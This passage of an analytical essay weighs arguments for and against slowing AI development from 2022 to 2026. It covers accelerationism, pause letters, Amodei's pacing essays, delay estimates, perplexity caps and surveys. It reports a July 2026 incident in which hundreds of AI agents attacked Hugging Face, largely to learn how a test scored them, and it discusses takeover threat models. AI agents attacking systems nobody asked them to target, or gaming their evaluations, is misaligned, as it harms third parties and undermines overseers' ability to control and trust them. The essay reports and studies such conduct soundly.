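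Goertzel's suspicion is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it does not settle whether slowing down is wise, because a slowdown could both profit Anthropic and make everyone safer. The objection about elitism applies even more strongly to his own earlier idea, since the Nanny would have needed far more central power than anything Amodei proposed.

### Arguments for speed from 2022 to 2025

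Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as a social media movement. One of its founders wrote as "Beff Jezos", and *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The founders argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. They saw life, markets and intelligence as continuing this process, and concluded that people should help it along, even if the minds that result are not biological. But the spread of disease also follows the laws of thermodynamics, and that is not a reason to assist it. The founders' conclusion therefore requires a separate moral premise.

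The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI leads to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Many engineers and investors added "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, to their profiles. AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to move quickly, so it is unclear whether the movement sped up AI development.

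OpenAI made a more careful case for haste in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023). Altman distinguished when AGI arrives from how fast it improves afterwards, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff. In their view, an early start would leave less of a compute overhang and make coordination easier, while a slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn from real systems.

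OpenAI's later conduct fitted the first half of this argument better than the second. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's supply of chips. An early start cannot use up spare hardware if the same people are adding hardware as fast as they can. By late 2026 progress was speeding up instead of staying slow. But the prediction about learning has partly come true, since researchers now study dangerous behaviour in real systems that did not exist in 2023. Nobody can tell whether the takeoff would have been even faster if OpenAI had waited.

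The first large attempt to slow AI came a month after Altman's essay. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced such a pause. Musk signed, although he had registered a new AI company that month.

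A request for six months also left open what anyone should do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research on the models, but a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to write laws and develop ways to inspect laboratories, which they still largely lacked three years later.

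Matthew Barnett and two colleagues founded the company Mechanize in 2025 to help automate all work. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), they argue that people have little control over which technologies arrive. Separate inventors often reach the same invention at nearly the same time. Isolated civilisations also developed many of the same things. The Spaniards who reached Mexico, for example, found cities, markets and courts much like their own. The founders conclude that full automation will come whatever anyone does, so the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to others.

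Mechanize's evidence is much stronger on whether an invention will eventually arrive than on when. The Americas and Eurasia both developed farming and cities, but often thousands of years apart, and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions depends on such differences. A ten-year delay would not show up on this scale, but it could still determine whether safety research finishes in time. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in its conclusion. If nobody can change the date much, as it argues, its own efforts to hasten automation achieve little.

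### The summer and autumn of 2026

Calls to slow down became much louder after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the investigators' findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them. More than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the industry to slow down. In 2023, most signatories of such calls had come from outside these companies.

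OpenAI made its first pause in August. According to 80,000 Hours, it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025, the company had written into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

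In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do further safety and security work. It later said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it had not known whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. The pause is evidence that a company can stop by itself for a short time, but weaker evidence about longer pauses, since each further week probably does more competitive harm as rivals pull ahead.

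In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano then warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Only months before, he had ended a different essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, with the words "We have no time to lose", which Haggstrom read as a call to press ahead at full speed. Now he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons:

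- Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.
- The Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well, but he offered no measurement of that reduction, which is a necessary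 input to the timing models.

Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within days. Other reactions showed that the companies could promise little on their own. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", while the Chinese government dismissed the appeal as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Later in September the leading American developers signed an accord at the White House and agreed, among other things, to admit outside evaluators.

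Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, supports the accord but wants companies to use their computing power differently. Writing for Townhall, he cites an estimate that leading developers spend less than 40% of it on running models for users. He wants them to commit at least 75% to serving businesses, researchers and the public, and he wants the government to aim at curing cancer. The proposal is meant to hasten the benefits of AI without hastening its self-improvement. It would work only to the extent that current models can find cures, and the two uses are hard to separate because AI researchers can use the same models as other scientists.

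### How much time a delay buys

On 30 November Amodei announced further measures in a second essay. Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company would move more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, and that Amodei denied the delay was a response to any particular incident. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before it used a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wanted the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer.

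A six-week delay may postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with a computer model. The next table gives the median results from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
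| Waiting 14 days before each new model helps with AI research | about 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks until automation of nearly all office work |
| Waiting 60–90 days each time | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

A late training run delays progress only a little because the rest of the research continues, and the engineers can use better methods to make up most of the lost time once the run starts. A waiting period applies to every generation of models, so its effects add up. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay, and he calls the figures for the longer waits highly uncertain.

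The less such a delay actually postpones superintelligence, the less moral harm it does. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, postponing it by six weeks would lead to almost seven million deaths at the present death rate, and postponing it by two and a half days would lead to about 400,000. Critics who object to the deaths and critics who call the delay useless therefore cannot both be entirely right.

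Lifland wants a real pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, and the American lead is far shorter. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two men disagree mainly about how much time safety needs and whether good practice inside one country can provide it.

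Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody else saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had first disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, listing it among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that there was probably some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares began trading on 19 November and rose about 7% on the morning after the essay, although an index change that day also forced some funds to buy.

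Anthropic has made a larger sacrifice with less publicity. Tech Trenches reports that the company held back its model Mythos from February to June, and that Amodei thought it had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. It still released new Claude models in September and on 9 November. A company can keep selling products while slowing work on the next generation of models, which carries most of the danger. But the public sees only the products and has to trust the company's account of its training schedule.

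Anthropic also hopes to influence its rivals by example, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let other companies know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practices. He admits that being ahead makes Anthropic's example more influential but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. He considers this a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Nobody has measured how much faster or safer the industry is because Anthropic exists.

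### Limits on superintelligence itself

In November Christiano gave three public lectures on the danger of an AI takeover. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and until this year led safety work at the American government's main AI agency, but he was speaking for himself. He called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He used "takeover" to mean that people who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said that his probabilities were not based on a quantitative model or a set of similar past events, and that any number was somebody's opinion.

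Christiano's career shows how safety work can hasten the technology it is meant to control. He helped invent a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. The method made models better at following instructions, and it was a key technique behind ChatGPT, which brought the industry far more customers and money. Others might have developed the same method soon after, so its effect on the date of a singularity is as uncertain as the effect of Yudkowsky's warnings.

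Any agreed limit on AI has to be set on something measurable. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as that measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower figures mean better prediction. If a model gives the correct continuations probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the inverse of their geometric mean. On average, it is as unsure as if it had to choose among four equally likely continuations. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures even though they helped competitors see where it stood.

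Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Laboratories measure perplexity on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach, and near that minimum, small reductions might bring large increases in ability. Most seriously, letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within an agreed limit and still build something much more powerful, unless the limit included other tests.

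OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. They asked every leading laboratory to make the same commitment. They also proposed limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people, which would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

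This is a large change from 2023, when the argument was about when AGI should arrive and how fast it should improve. The new kind of limit concerns how far it may improve. Altman said this was not a natural position for him. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him as writing that he loves "technological acceleration" but loves people more.

The promise is weaker than it sounds because it binds OpenAI only if OpenAI believes that control is at stake. A company that always thought its next system was controllable could keep the promise and never slow down. In the statement, OpenAI sets no perplexity figure at which development must stop, and it still calls building smarter AI imperative. The promise does give the public and other laboratories something to hold the company to, and OpenAI's earlier pauses make it more credible than it would have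 been from a company that had never paused.

Other companies have moved less. In late November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control to self-improving machines and urged the industry to leave its "default path". The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place.

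Some insiders think the companies exaggerate how much their choices depend on each other. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of three leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of them, put the chance of human extinction at about a half and said that companies could simply stop on their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said he would leave if he did not believe that his work reduced the danger. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and had published 12 of 22 interviews, many of them with safety staff. The series therefore shows that some people in the laboratories hold such views, but not how many.

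### Surveys of AI researchers

The best evidence about researchers in general comes from AI Impacts, whose survey Katja Grace has led four times. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part, as Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that a change of speed would affect all projects equally. They answered as follows:

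| Preferred pace in 2023 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| The current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 38% wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower, so there was no majority for either. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* notes that the group that wanted much faster progress was three times as large as the one that wanted much slower progress. The question was about worldwide progress and assumed that all projects would change speed together, so respondents did not have to consider the risk of falling behind a rival. A researcher who chose "somewhat slower" might still oppose a pause by one company or country. "The current speed" meant the speed of 2023, which was lower than today's.

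In September 2026, AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey, based on answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the results. The median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, and a quarter of the researchers said 25% or more. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task also moved from 2047 to 2042.

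About one in ten of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the replies. If 51% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from about 5% to 95%, though it is unlikely to be near either end. In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues compared response rates and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But such a comparison can only use what the surveyors already know about the people who didn't reply, which doesn't include their opinion of the risk.

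The sample is biased in other ways. Staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of the field may include too many people who are optimistic about its potential. The answers also predate the events of 2026, so they cannot show what researchers thought after the Hugging Face attack.

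Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In a 2024 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. Being able to do every task should mean being able to do every job, so many respondents must have answered at least one of the questions without thinking it through. A change of audience can matter as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a version of the extinction question that organisers asked before a public event at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and the organisers had added the condition that AI development would continue unimpeded.

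In a more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% thought developers should slow work on the most advanced systems. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, though almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the sample is so small that the 40% could be off by nearly ten percentage points in either direction.

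Another headline figure combines researchers who would slow AI with those who would stop it. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This majority may agree on little beyond the direction, since it would include both someone who wants a year of tests and someone who wants a permanent ban.

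### Surveys of the public

The American public has been more cautious than researchers since pollsters began asking. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. AI Impacts found researchers almost evenly divided the same year. Differences between the questions may explain part of the gap, because the researchers could choose the current speed and had to imagine every project changing pace together.

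The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence at the time, and the 64% includes people with different opinions. Someone who expects proof within a year and wants to proceed immediately afterwards gives the same answer as someone who thinks proof is impossible. Few people would say they want superhuman AI before it is safe, so the result depends on how strictly respondents understood "proven".

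Another poll from that autumn asked about AI's dangers but not about the pace of its development. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports the results of the poll, in which YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Some 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought people were likely to lose control of it. The question gave no time frame, and someone who expects the disaster in 300 years might see no reason to slow down today. Someone who thinks it unlikely might still find a small risk unacceptable.

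In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. A person can like today's systems and fear later ones, so this is not necessarily a contradiction, though commentators sometimes treat it as one.

Polls from 2026 point the same way. 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, though people who say "too fast" might want anything from a few weeks' delay to a complete stop. Thayer mentions a September poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development, but he gives neither the sample nor the exact question. Respondents in these polls were not told how many cures might be missed by waiting, or asked how large a risk they would accept to avoid missing them.

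The surveys also cover very few of the people a singularity would affect. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, far short of the solid majority whose consent Haggstrom asks for. Their answers are good evidence that American companies lack their own public's consent to go as fast as possible, but Americans cannot speak for people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who may die younger and gain more from new medicines.
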